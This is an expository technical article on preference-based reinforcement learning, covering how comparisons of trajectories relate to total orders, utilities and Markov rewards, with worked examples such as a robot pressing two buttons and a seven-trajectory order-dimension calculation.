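# Preference feedback as a total order over trajectories, and its relation to reward functions

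## How can a task be stated by comparing trajectories instead of giving rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, learns from the results of its actions. In the standard version, the agent receives a number called a reward after each action and learns to make its total reward as high as possible on average. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead compares two courses of behaviour, called trajectories, and says which is better. The agent has to infer the task from many such comparisons. Developers of large language models use a two-stage form of this method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first fit a reward function to people's comparisons, then train the model to earn a high reward.

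Fitting a reward in this way assumes that the comparisons form a ranking and that rewards for single steps can reproduce it. Either assumption can fail, so to say when they hold, we need to define exactly what people are comparing and what kind of relation their answers form.

Comparisons are useful because rewards are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving. A driver keeps a safe distance, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed and tries not to change lanes too often, and a reward function has to weigh these goals against each other. Abbeel and Ng knew how to drive but did not believe they could state the weights. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, added examples where numerical rewards cause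 problems. A robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera detects no dirt may cover the dirt up. In planning a cancer treatment, the patient's death should carry an infinitely negative reward, but infinite rewards break the usual algorithms, so the designer has to pick an arbitrary finite number, which someone comparing two courses of treatment does not have to do.

A drawback of comparisons is that they show which of two trajectories is better but not how much better it is. Hong, Li and colleagues (2024) stress this in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, noting that "much better" and "very slightly better" produce the same label.

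### The environment with the reward left out

The usual model of an agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process, or MDP. Abbeel and Ng introduced the notation MDP\R for such a process with the reward function R removed. (They wanted it for learning from demonstrations, not from comparisons, and they still assumed that the demonstrator was pursuing some unknown reward.) In the version of Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, an MDP\R is a tuple $(S, A, H, p, \mu)$:

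- $S$ is a finite set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself.
- $A$ is a finite set of actions.
- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the episode ends.
- $p$ gives the transition probabilities: $p_h(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that action $a$, taken in state $s$ at step $h$, leads to state $s'$.
- $\mu$ is the start distribution, which gives the chance of beginning in each state.

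The word "Markov" refers to $p$. The next state depends on the present state, the action and the step number, and on nothing earlier.

Definitions of the MDP\R differ slightly. Abbeel and Ng's tuple has no horizon but includes a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An MDP\R has no reward to discount, but Wirth and Fürnkranz noted in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) that $\gamma$ becomes relevant once one assumes a hidden reward behind the preferences.

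A trajectory is one complete run, $\tau = (s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$. There are at most $(|S| \cdot |A|)^H$ trajectories, a number that grows exponentially with the length $H$. Ten states, four actions and ten steps allow up to $40^{10}$ trajectories, about $10^{16}$, so people can compare only a tiny fraction of the pairs.

A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule of behaviour. It gives the probability of each action, and in general those probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far; a policy is Markovian if they depend only on the present state (and the step number). Together with the environment, a policy fixes how likely each trajectory is:

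$$d^\pi(\tau) = \mu(s_1)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H} \pi_h(a_h \mid \tau_{h-1}, s_h)\,\prod_{h=1}^{H-1} p_h(s_{h+1} \mid s_h, a_h)$$

Here $\tau_{h-1}$ is the part of the trajectory before step $h$. The first factor is the probability of the starting state, the second is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices, and the third is the product of the probabilities of the environment's responses. (Drago and colleagues print a single product in which the transitions also run up to $H$, which brings in a state $s_{H+1}$ that their trajectories do not contain. Here the transitions stop one step earlier, so that the probabilities add up to one.) A probability distribution over trajectories, such as $d^\pi$, is called a lottery in decision theory.

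Most of the difficulties of the subject appear in a very small example with one state, two steps and two actions, L and R. A robot, for instance, might press the left or the right of two buttons, twice. Since the state never changes, the actions alone identify a trajectory, and there are four: LL, LR, RL and RR. A policy that presses L with probability 0.6 at each step produces LL with probability 0.36, LR and RL with probability 0.24 each, and RR with probability 0.16. Another policy chooses the first button by tossing a fair coin and then presses the other one, so LR and RL each have probability 0.5. No Markovian policy can do this, because it would have to make LL impossible. To do that, it would have to rule out L either at the first step, which also rules out LR, or at the second, which also rules out RL.

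### What a label records

Preference learning starts from a list of answers to queries. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives a typical definition, in which the annotator receives a pair of trajectories $(\tau_a, \tau_b)$ as a query and returns the label $y = 1$ for a strict preference for $\tau_a$ and $y = 0$ otherwise. A dataset is then a set of triplets $(\tau_a, \tau_b, y)$, as in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), or a set of pairs with the preferred item first, as in the work of Hong and colleagues. Both of these works compare segments, which may be shorter than a full trajectory. The difference matters because a judgement about two whole trajectories does not carry over to their parts. As Wirth and Fürnkranz observed, nobody knows how the missing steps affected the judgement.

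Under the literal definition, a label of 0 can mean that $\tau_b$ is better, that the two trajectories are equally good, or that the annotator cannot compare them. Most datasets either treat all three cases as a win for $\tau_b$ or do not offer "equally good" and "cannot compare" as answers.

An annotator may have a fixed preference relation, in which case each label reports a piece of it, or may answer the same comparison differently when asked again, in which case each label is a draw from a probability distribution. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) treats both cases. Its "noiseless" labels follow a hidden reward function exactly, while its noisy labels come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring the trajectory with the higher total reward increases with the difference between the two totals.

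Both of those cases start from a hidden reward, which is common even in work described as "reward-free". Hong and colleagues use that term for their MDP but assume an unknown true reward. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) calls its approach reward-free because the agent never sees a reward, but in its controlled tests a reward function generates every label. Experimenters use simulated annotators because they are cheap and make it easy to measure success. However, such experiments cannot show whether people's preferences form a ranking, since the hidden reward already supplies one. Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025), who ran both simulated and human trials in *ICPL*, acknowledge this limitation of their simulated annotators. Real people sometimes give inconsistent answers or cannot rank two samples.

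### The vocabulary of relations

A preference relation is the set of all judgements of the form "$\tau'$ is at least as good as $\tau$", written $\tau \preceq \tau'$. Three further notions come from it. The trajectory $\tau'$ is strictly better if $\tau \preceq \tau'$ holds and $\tau' \preceq \tau$ does not. The two are tied, or equivalent, if both hold. They are incomparable if neither holds. Four properties then sort relations into kinds:

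- Reflexive: every trajectory is at least as good as itself.
- Transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Antisymmetric: two different trajectories never tie.
- Total: of any two trajectories, at least one is at least as good as the other, so no pair is incomparable.

A preorder is a reflexive and transitive relation. It is total if every pair of trajectories is comparable, though ties are allowed, and partial if some pairs may be incomparable. A total order is a total preorder that is also antisymmetric, so distinct trajectories cannot tie.

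Ties and incomparable pairs are easy to confuse because the annotator picks no winner in either case. Slightly improving one of the options can tell them apart. Suppose one drive, X, is faster and another, Y, is safer, and a passenger favours neither. A third drive, X⁺, is the same as X but a minute quicker. If X and Y were tied, then by transitivity the passenger would have to prefer X⁺ to Y, but if they were incomparable, the passenger may still favour neither. Wirth and colleagues trace incomparability to judgements like this one, which use several criteria at once.

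The four trajectories of the button example have $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ total orders, or strict rankings. Allowing ties raises the count to 75 total preorders, and also allowing incomparable pairs raises it to 355 preorders.

Papers on preference learning often use "total order" for something weaker than the definition above. For Wirth and Fürnkranz it means that no two sequences are incomparable, and their notation permits ties. They add that a total order guarantees a single best solution, which is true of the strict notion but false if two trajectories tie for first place. Wirth and colleagues exclude ties by requiring that exactly one of the two strict preferences holds for each pair. But they do not mention transitivity, and without it the relation need not be an order. In the button example, four trajectories make six pairs, and one winner per pair gives $2^6 = 64$ possible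 sets of answers. Only 24 of these are rankings. The other 40 contain a cycle, such as LL over LR, LR over RL, and RL over LL. Someone who reads "the preferences form a total order" therefore has to check whether the writer assumed transitivity and meant to exclude ties.

### Four ways of adding preferences

Learning from comparisons is more than twenty years old, according to Drago and colleagues, but for a long time it had no settled formal basis. Wirth and Fürnkranz wrote in 2013 that researchers had not agreed on how to define a preference or what to assume about the underlying decision process. The algorithms in their survey differ even in what they compare. One early method, preference-based policy iteration, compares two runs that start from the same state with different first actions, and uses the preference between them to learn a ranking of the actions in that state. Another searches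 for a utility function that agrees with preferences over complete trajectories.

Wirth and Fürnkranz proposed expressing preferences over actions, states and trajectories in one form, as preferences between sequences of state–action pairs. Preferences between trajectories already have this form. A preference between two actions in a state becomes a preference between two sequences of length one. A preference for one state over another becomes a set of such preferences, one for each combination of actions available in the two states.

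Later papers attach preferences to the environment in several ways. Drago and colleagues use a fixed relation over trajectories, while Wirth and colleagues use a table of probabilities. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) treats a ranking of trajectories as one possible meaning of "task". *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) compares lotteries over trajectories.

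| Model | Environment | Preferences taken as given | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-based MDP | MDP\R with finite horizon | One fixed preorder over trajectories, with ties and incomparable pairs allowed | What follows from comparisons alone? |
| MDP with preferences | MDP\R with a discount factor | For each pair of trajectories, the probability that the expert prefers the first | How should an agent learn from an expert who errs? |
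| Trajectory ordering | Finite MDP\R with one start state and a discount factor | A partial ordering of trajectories of N steps | Can a step-by-step reward express this task? |
| Direct Preference Process | Observations, actions and a finite horizon; responses may depend on the whole history | A binary relation over lotteries | Does a best policy exist when no reward lies behind the preferences? |

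**The preference-based MDP.** Drago and colleagues write it as $(S, A, H, p, \mu, \preceq)$. They assume no hidden reward and no random process that generates the answers. An owner who wants the robot to press each button once could rank LR and RL as tied, put both above LL and RR, and leave LL and RR incomparable. (The name is older than this model. *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) already used it for an MDP with a preference relation over histories.)

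Drago and colleagues compare this model with two numerical ones. A utility assigns a number, or a list of numbers, to each whole trajectory, while a Markov reward assigns numbers to each step. Moving from preferences to utilities to Markov rewards reduces expressive power but makes computation easier. The best policy can be found efficiently with Markov rewards, but the problem is intractable with general utilities. Both numerical models also require the designer to specify how much better one trajectory is than another, which comparisons do not. The preference-based MDP has no ready-made notion of a good policy, so somebody has to define one separately.

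Wirth and colleagues define an **MDP with preferences** as a sextuple $(S, A, \mu, \delta, \gamma, \rho)$, where $\delta$ is the transition model and $\rho(\tau_i \succ \tau_j)$ is the probability that the expert prefers $\tau_i$ to $\tau_j$. The agent does not know $\rho$ and sees only a finite set of preferences drawn from it, which may contradict each other because the expert can err. Of the four models, this one is closest to the data that annotators produce. Yu and colleagues adopted it as recently as 2025 for a system in which a language model writes reward functions and people compare videos of the results.

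The aim in this model is to find a policy that complies with the observed preferences as far as possible. A policy satisfies the preference $\tau_1 \succ \tau_2$ if it makes $\tau_1$ more probable than $\tau_2$. The robot that presses L with probability 0.6 satisfies "LL over RR", because LL has probability 0.36 and RR has 0.16, but it violates "RR over RL", because RL has probability 0.24. Wirth and colleagues concede that this requirement is weak, because the difference in probability can be tiny. They therefore define a loss for each preference, the probability of $\tau_2$ minus that of $\tau_1$, and minimise a weighted sum of these losses.

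The definition gives odd results when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one action wins a prize a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise. Everyone prefers the run with the prize, but no policy can satisfy that preference, because the environment sets the odds between the two runs. So this notion of compliance suits nearly deterministic settings better than risky ones.

**The trajectory ordering.** Abel and colleagues begin with a thought experiment. Alice has a task in mind, and Bob is an agent who maximises reward. What the task is and how Alice conveys it to Bob are separate questions, and reward is an answer only to the second. One way for Alice to spell out her task is to order the trajectories of $N$ steps from the start state $s_0$. She might, for instance, want Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a subgoal within twenty. A reward function $R$ realises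 her ordering if the discounted return of each trajectory,

$$R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\,R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots + \gamma^{N-1} R(s_{N-1}, a_{N-1}),$$

puts the trajectories in the same order. Abel and colleagues call the ordering partial, so Alice may leave pairs open, and since they let her demand that two trajectories have equal returns, it is strictly speaking a preorder.

The environment is finite and known to Alice, the discount factor is part of it, and the reward may depend on the current state and action (or also the next state) but never on the history. These deliberate restrictions make the vague question of whether rewards can capture goals precise enough to have a yes-or-no answer for each ordering. One of the paper's test cases closely resembles the button example. It has two states, visited one after the other, with two actions in each, and the ordering ranks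 the trajectories that use each action once above those that repeat an action.

In the Direct Preference Process, Colaço Carr and colleagues replace states with observations, and the next observation may depend on everything that came before. In their chatbot example, the observations are the user's messages and the actions are the model's replies, and what a user writes next depends on more than the last reply. They also change what is compared, defining the preference relation $\preceq$ on lotteries over complete trajectories. This relation need not be transitive, and theorems that require transitivity or other such conditions assume them explicitly. A policy is optimal if, after every history that can occur in the environment, the lottery it produces from there on is at least as good as any other policy's.

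A relation over lotteries includes a relation over trajectories, because each trajectory is equivalent to a lottery that yields it for certain. But a ranking of trajectories does not settle every comparison between lotteries. Someone who ranks LL over LR over RL over RR has not yet said whether LR for certain is better or worse than a fair coin toss between LL and RR. The Direct Preference Process includes that judgement in its input. Policies produce lotteries, so this is the right model for asking which policies are best, but it requires far more judgements from the person. Four trajectories already give infinitely many lotteries, and annotators in practice compare trajectories or segments. Colaço Carr and colleagues set aside the question of how to obtain the relation.

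*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) defines a fifth model, the Markov decision contest, which compares single steps instead of whole trajectories. A step is a state together with an action. A function $M$ assigns each pair of steps a number that is positive if the first step is preferable and changes sign if the two swap places. Unlike a binary label, this number records a degree of preference. The definition also allows cycles, in which one step is preferred to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Earlier models with preferences over whole histories needed a finite horizon, but the contest also covers tasks that never end and so have no complete trajectories to compare.

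## When can comparisons of trajectories be arranged in one ranking?

If a set of comparisons contains a cycle, which the Markov decision contest allows, no ranking from best to worst agrees with all of them. If such a ranking exists, one can number the trajectories in order, and a learning algorithm can use the numbers instead of the comparisons. For a finite set of trajectories, finding a ranking and finding suitable numbers are the same problem.

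### Numbers for a finite set

Drago and colleagues call a utility $u$ (one number for each whole trajectory) compatible with a preference relation if, for every pair of trajectories,

$$\tau \preceq \tau' \iff u(\tau) \le u(\tau').$$

A utility is compatible with a preference relation if it gives better trajectories higher numbers and tied trajectories equal numbers. A relation on a finite set has a compatible utility exactly when it is a total preorder, meaning it is transitive and compares every pair.

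Half of this is immediate. Any two numbers can be compared by size, and "no larger than" is transitive, so a preference relation that matches the order of some numbers has both properties.

For the other half, start with a total preorder and let $u(\tau)$ be the number of trajectories that rank no higher than $\tau$, including $\tau$ itself:

$$u(\tau) = |\{\sigma : \sigma \preceq \tau\}|.$$

Two checks show that this utility is compatible:

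- Suppose $\tau \preceq \tau'$. By transitivity, every trajectory that ranks no higher than $\tau$ also ranks no higher than $\tau'$. So $u(\tau) \le u(\tau')$.
- Suppose $\tau \preceq \tau'$ does not hold. No pair is incomparable, so $\tau$ must be strictly better. Everything that counts towards $u(\tau')$ then counts towards $u(\tau)$ as well, and $\tau$ itself counts towards $u(\tau)$ but not towards $u(\tau')$. So $u(\tau) > u(\tau')$.

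Suppose the owner of the robot that presses the left or right button twice ranks LR and RL as tied for first, LL next and RR last. Counting gives RR the number 1, LL the number 2, and both LR and RL the number 4. Drago and colleagues suggest a simpler rule, which gives the trajectory in place $i$ from the top the number $|T| - i$, where $|T|$ is the number of trajectories. Their rule works for strict rankings, but unlike counting, it would give tied trajectories different numbers because they occupy different places.

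Only the order of these numbers matters. Replacing 1, 2, 4, 4 with 0, 1, 1000, 1000 gives another utility compatible with the same ranking, as does any change that keeps higher numbers higher and equal numbers equal. The gap between 2 and 4 therefore doesn't measure how much better LR is than LL. Adding up the rewards along each trajectory also gives a utility, so comparisons that follow from a hidden reward function always form a total preorder.

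### Comparisons that leave pairs out

*Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) represents a preference dataset as a directed graph. The trajectories are points, and each label is an arrow from the worse trajectory to the better one. With $N$ trajectories and at most one label per pair, the graph has at most $N(N-1)/2$ arrows, and usually far fewer, because annotators rarely compare every pair.

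A finite set of strict comparisons extends to a total order exactly when it has no cycle. For example, the labels A over B, B over C and C over A form a cycle. Any ranking that agrees with the first two puts A above C, which contradicts the third.

If there is no cycle, the trajectories can be arranged in a ranking that agrees with every label. We start at any trajectory and keep following arrows to better ones. This walk never visits a trajectory twice, and there are only finitely many, so it must stop at a trajectory that no label ranks below another. We put that trajectory at the top of the ranking, delete it and its arrows, and repeat the procedure with the rest. Each trajectory is placed only after every trajectory that beats it, so the finished ranking agrees with every label. This procedure is called topological sorting, and it takes time proportional to the number of trajectories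 plus the number of labels.

Usually, many rankings fit the same comparisons. Suppose the robot's owner has said only that LL is better than LR and better than RL. Eight of the 24 strict rankings put LL ahead of both, so all eight fit the owner's labels. A learned reward function also implies comparisons between the pairs the owner didn't compare, and these come from the form of the model and the way it was trained.

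The algorithm of Bewley and colleagues begins with this same problem. Before it tries to assign rewards to single steps, it treats each trajectory as one unit and estimates a number $g_i$ for it. Such numbers agree with every label if the preferred trajectory always has the higher one, and by the result above, numbers like that exist exactly when the graph has no cycle. Bewley and colleagues choose the numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, by minimising

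$$\sum_{(i,j)} \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,g_i - g_j}\bigr),$$

where the sum runs over all labels that prefer trajectory $j$ to trajectory $i$. If the labels have no cycle, this sum has no minimum. Take any numbers that agree with all the labels and double them, and the sum gets smaller; double them again and it gets smaller still. The scale is therefore arbitrary, and Bewley and colleagues fix it by setting the standard deviation of the numbers to the average trajectory length. If the only labels are A over B, B over C and C over A, the sum does have a minimum, with all three numbers equal. The annotator gave three strict answers and the fitted numbers show a three-way tie.

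For infinite sets the walk may never stop. For instance, if every whole number is better than the one before it, there is no best one to put at the top. A ranking still exists. Strict comparisons without cycles become a partial order once we add everything that follows by transitivity, and Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order is contained in a total order. His proof rests on the fact that if $x$ and $y$ are incomparable, we can declare $x$ better than $y$ and add whatever follows from that without creating a cycle. Settling infinitely many pairs this way requires the axiom of choice, so in general the theorem guarantees a ranking without giving a way to construct one.

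The condition is slightly different for datasets that let annotators answer "equally good", and is due to the economist Kotaro Suzumura. A set of judgements of the form "at least as good as" extends to a total preorder exactly when no cycle of such judgements includes a strict preference. A cycle containing only ties is allowed because all the trajectories in it can share one rank.

Recorded ties can violate this condition even when the annotator's answers are sensible. Suppose a passenger compares drives of 10, 11 and 12 minutes, prefers shorter ones, and does not notice a difference of one minute. The passenger calls 10 and 11 equally good, calls 11 and 12 equally good, and prefers 10 to 12. So 12 is at least as good as 11, 11 is at least as good as 10, and 10 is strictly better than 12. This is a cycle with a strict preference, so no total preorder agrees with all three answers. If the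 dataset omits the two ties, only the strict comparison remains, and a total preorder can agree with it.

### Comparing every pair

When an annotator compares every pair and always names a winner, any cycle includes three trajectories that form a cycle themselves. Suppose $A_1$ beats $A_2$, $A_2$ beats $A_3$, and so on up to $A_k$, which beats $A_1$, where $k$ is at least four. If $A_3$ beats $A_1$, then $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$ form a cycle of three. If $A_1$ beats $A_3$, removing $A_2$ leaves a cycle of length $k-1$. Repeating this step eventually gives a cycle of three.

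Checking all $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triples is therefore enough to test a complete set of answers for consistency, but counting wins is faster. In a ranking of $n$ trajectories, the best one has $n-1$ wins, the next has $n-2$, and so on down to zero. Conversely, if all the win counts differ, they must be these numbers. The trajectory with $n-1$ wins then beats all the others, the one with $n-2$ wins beats all but the top one, and so on, so sorting by wins reproduces every answer. If two trajectories have the same number of wins, the answers contain a cycle.

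Neither test works on incomplete data. If an annotator prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, but has never compared A with C or B with D, the labels contain a cycle of four and no cycle of three. If the annotator then compared A with C, either answer would create a cycle of three.

How much does it tell us if a set of answers passes the test? One benchmark is an annotator who tosses a coin for each pair. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and so $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ equally likely sets of answers, of which $n!$ are rankings. The annotator passes with probability

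$$\frac{n!}{2^{\,n(n-1)/2}}.$$

| Trajectories | Pairs | Chance that coin tosses give a ranking | Most questions that merge sort asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.375 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.117 | 8 |
| 10 | 45 | about 1 in 10 million | 25 |
| 100 | 4,950 | about $10^{-1332}$ | 573 |

With three trajectories, random answers produce a consistent ranking three times out of four, so a consistent triple is very weak evidence that an annotator has a ranking in mind. The absence of cycles among ten trajectories practically rules out random answers, but this shows little, since hardly any annotator answers every question at random. An annotator who is reliable on obvious pairs and guesses on close ones would avoid cycles much more often than the table suggests.

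The last column of the table gives the number of questions needed with merge sort, a more efficient method. Merge sort splits the trajectories into two halves, ranks each half in the same way, and then merges the two rankings by repeatedly comparing the best remaining trajectory from each. For 100 trajectories it needs at most 573 questions, while comparing all pairs takes 4,950. No method can do much better, because no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the rankings that are still possible. Any method therefore needs at least $\log_2(n!)$ questions for some annotators, which is 525 for $n = 100$. Ranking every trajectory is still infeasible with sorting, because the roughly $10^{16}$ trajectories of the ten-state environment mentioned earlier would require about $5 \times 10^{17}$ answers.

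Sorting reduces the number of comparisons by assuming transitivity, so it cannot test that assumption. Merge sort never requests a comparison whose result follows from earlier ones, so the answers it collects never contain a cycle. Suppose an annotator prefers LL to LR, LR to RL, and RL to LL. A sorting procedure that requests the first two comparisons returns the ranking LL, LR, RL and stops. Starting instead with LR against RL and then RL against LL would give LR, RL, LL. Neither dataset would reveal that the annotator's preferences form a cycle.

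Bewley and colleagues had each new trajectory from their agent compared with a batch drawn at random from the earlier ones, rather than using either method. Random comparisons can expose a cycle, but if the batches are small, most triples remain incomplete and most cycles of three go unnoticed.

### Infinitely many trajectories

With finitely many states, actions and steps, there are finitely many trajectories, so the counting argument is enough. Colaço Carr and colleagues justify their finite horizon on practical grounds, because human labellers rank the trajectories and training therefore has only a finite number of time steps. But infinite sets of trajectories can arise in theory. A task that never ends has infinitely long trajectories. An aircraft's position and speed can take a continuum of values, so the flight tasks of Bewley and colleagues have infinitely many possible trajectories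 even over a few steps.

If the trajectories can be listed as $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \sigma_3, \dots$, the counting argument still works with a small change. The count could now be infinite, so let $\sigma_k$ contribute $2^{-k}$ instead of 1. The total is then always finite, and the two checks still hold. Every total preorder on a countable set therefore has a compatible utility.

For uncountable sets a further condition is necessary, which goes back to work that the economist Gerard Debreu published in 1954. A total preorder has a compatible utility exactly when some countable set $Z$ of trajectories separates all the strict preferences. This means that whenever $\tau'$ is strictly better than $\tau$, there is a $z$ in $Z$ with $\tau \preceq z \preceq \tau'$. The members of $Z$ act like the marks on a ruler. Given such a set, listed as $z_1, z_2, \dots$, one can define

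$$u(\tau) = \sum_{k:\, z_k \preceq \tau} 2^{-k} + \sum_{k:\, z_k \prec \tau} 2^{-k}.$$

If $\tau'$ is strictly better than $\tau$, the mark $z$ between them is either strictly better than $\tau$ or tied with it. In the first case, $z$ adds to the first sum for $\tau'$ but not for $\tau$. In the second, $z$ is strictly worse than $\tau'$, so it adds to the second sum for $\tau'$ but not for $\tau$. Either way, $\tau'$ gets the higher number. Tied trajectories get the same number because the same marks lie below them.

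Some total orders have no such set of marks. Suppose the robot presses L or R forever. To compare two trajectories, we ignore the first press and find the earliest later press at which they differ. The trajectory with L there is better. If they differ only in the first press, the one that starts with L is better. This rule can compare any two trajectories, is transitive, and produces no ties.

Yet it has no compatible utility. Let $x$ be everything the robot does from the second press onwards. For each $x$, the trajectory that starts with L and continues with $x$ is strictly better than the one that starts with R and continues with $x$, so a compatible utility would give them different values, with an interval between them. The intervals for different $x$ could not overlap, because if $x$ is better than $y$, both trajectories that end in $x$ are better than both that end in $y$. Each interval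 contains a rational number, so each $x$ could be matched with a different rational number. This is impossible because there are uncountably many infinite sequences $x$ and only countably many rational numbers.

This ranking is lexicographic, meaning that it compares features in order of priority, as a dictionary compares letters. Some lexicographic rankings of infinite trajectories have utilities. If a ranking compares the first press, then the second, and so on, we can define a utility by adding $3^{-k}$ for every L at step $k$. If two trajectories first differ at step $k$, the one with L there has the higher utility, because all the later terms together total at most half of $3^{-k}$. (Up to a constant factor, this utility is a discounted return, with a reward of 1 for each L and a discount factor of one third.) The previous example has no utility because its tie-breaker comes after uncountably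 many higher-priority distinctions.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, cite the best-known example of an order that cannot be preserved when points are mapped to a line: the points of a square, ordered by their first coordinate, with the second breaking ties. They are interested in tasks with strict priorities, such as satisfying a critical safety requirement above all else, or reaching a goal first and saving time second.

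A single number can express such priorities when there are finitely many trajectories. For example, if every run lasts less than 1,000 minutes, a run can earn 1,000 points for reaching the goal and lose one point per minute. Any run that reaches the goal then scores higher than any run that does not, and otherwise faster runs score higher than slower ones.

The square appears when one ranks policies, because their action probabilities vary continuously. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with three states, visited in order. The agent has two actions in the first state, two in the second and one in the third. There are four trajectories, as in the button example, so any total preorder of them has a utility. One can instead rank the policies by the probability of a certain action in the first state, breaking ties by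 the probability of a certain action in the second. These two probabilities make each policy a point in a square, and the argument about non-overlapping intervals shows that no assignment of real numbers to policies reproduces the ranking.

Lists of numbers can represent the ranking if they are compared lexicographically. For the robot that presses forever, two numbers are enough, one for the later presses and one for the first. Shakerinava and colleagues build on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. The theorem assigns such lists to lotteries when the ranking meets all the usual conditions except continuity, which rules out an infinitely bad outcome.

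### When some pairs are incomparable

So far every pair has had a winner or a tie, at least in principle. If some pairs are incomparable, like the fast drive and the safe one, the preferences form only a partial preorder. Assigning each trajectory a single number cannot reproduce these preferences exactly, because any two numbers are comparable.

Lists of numbers can, with a different way of comparing the lists. For Drago and colleagues, a utility with $m$ numbers, $u(\tau) = (u_1(\tau), \dots, u_m(\tau))$, is compatible with a partial preorder if

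$$\tau \preceq \tau' \iff u_i(\tau) \le u_i(\tau') \text{ for every } i.$$

When no number has priority, one trajectory is better than another if it is at least as high on every number and higher on at least one. If it is higher on one number and lower on another, the two are incomparable. The pairs (2, 2) for LR and RL, (1, 0) for LL and (0, 1) for RR exactly express the preferences of the owner who wants each button pressed once and cannot compare LL with RR.

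The order dimension is the smallest number of entries that such lists need. If we treat tied trajectories as one, a linear extension is a total order that agrees with every strict preference. It also ranks the incomparable pairs. A set of linear extensions reproduces the original relation if, for every incomparable pair, some extensions rank it one way and others rank it the opposite way. The order dimension is the size of the smallest such set.

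Theorem 4.1 of Drago and colleagues states that a compatible utility with that many numbers exists and that none has fewer. Each linear extension in a smallest set can supply one number, such as the trajectory's place counted from the bottom. One trajectory is then at least as high as another on every number exactly when it ranks at least as high in every extension. Conversely, any compatible utility with $m$ numbers gives $m$ linear extensions. The $i$-th extension sorts the trajectories by $u_i$ and uses the other numbers to break ties.

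The order dimension need not match the number of criteria the annotator has in mind, so a utility with two numbers is not evidence that the annotator was weighing two things. If one trajectory is preferred to another only when it does at least as well on each of five criteria, the dimension is at most five, but it may be lower. For example, if 100 trajectories are all incomparable with each other, two numbers per trajectory are enough. The first number can rank the trajectories in any order, and the second can rank them in the reverse order.

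By Theorem 4.2 of the same paper, constructing a compatible utility with the shortest possible list of numbers is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Drago, Mussi and Metelli note in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, a workshop version of the work, that even verifying that the order dimension is at most $k$ is NP-hard for $k \geq 3$. Under the standard assumption that NP ≠ ZPP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a list within a factor of $|T|^{1-\epsilon}$ of the shortest, for any $\epsilon > 0$. A list of $|T|$ numbers always suffices, so when $\epsilon$ is small, even this factor would be a very weak guarantee.

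Drago and colleagues therefore give a method that runs in polynomial time and accepts lists that may be too long. It relies on the width of the relation, which is the size of the largest set of trajectories that are all incomparable with each other. The dimension is never greater than the width. The method works as follows:

1. Draw the preferences as a graph and cover all the trajectories with as few chains as possible, where a chain is a set in which every pair is comparable. The number of chains needed equals the width, $w$.
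2. For each chain, build a linear extension in which every member of the chain ranks above all the trajectories that are incomparable with it.
3. Turn each of the $w$ linear extensions into a utility, for instance by numbering the places from the bottom, and combine the results into a list of $w$ numbers.

This reproduces the incomparable pairs because the two members of such a pair must lie in different chains, and each ranks above the other in the extension built for its own chain.

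Their example has seven trajectories. The strict preferences are $\tau_2$ over $\tau_1$, $\tau_4$ over $\tau_1$, $\tau_7$ over $\tau_3$, $\tau_5$ over both $\tau_4$ and $\tau_7$, and $\tau_6$ over both $\tau_2$ and $\tau_5$, along with everything that follows by transitivity. The trajectories $\tau_2$, $\tau_3$ and $\tau_4$ are all incomparable with each other, and no four trajectories are, so the width is three. The three chains are $\{\tau_1, \tau_2, \tau_6\}$, $\{\tau_3, \tau_7, \tau_5\}$ and $\{\tau_4\}$. Numbering the places in the three resulting orders from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) gives these lists:

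| Trajectory | Order for $\{\tau_1, \tau_2, \tau_6\}$ | Order for $\{\tau_3, \tau_7, \tau_5\}$ | Order for $\{\tau_4\}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau_1$ | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| $\tau_2$ | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| $\tau_3$ | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| $\tau_4$ | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| $\tau_5$ | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| $\tau_6$ | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| $\tau_7$ | 2 | 5 | 4 |

For instance, $\tau_5$ is better than $\tau_4$ because it is higher in all three columns. It is incomparable to $\tau_2$ because it is lower in the first column and higher in the second. The third column is unnecessary, because whenever one trajectory is higher than another in both of the first two columns, it is also higher in the third. The first two columns therefore reproduce the relation, and the order dimension is two, one less than the number of columns the method produced.

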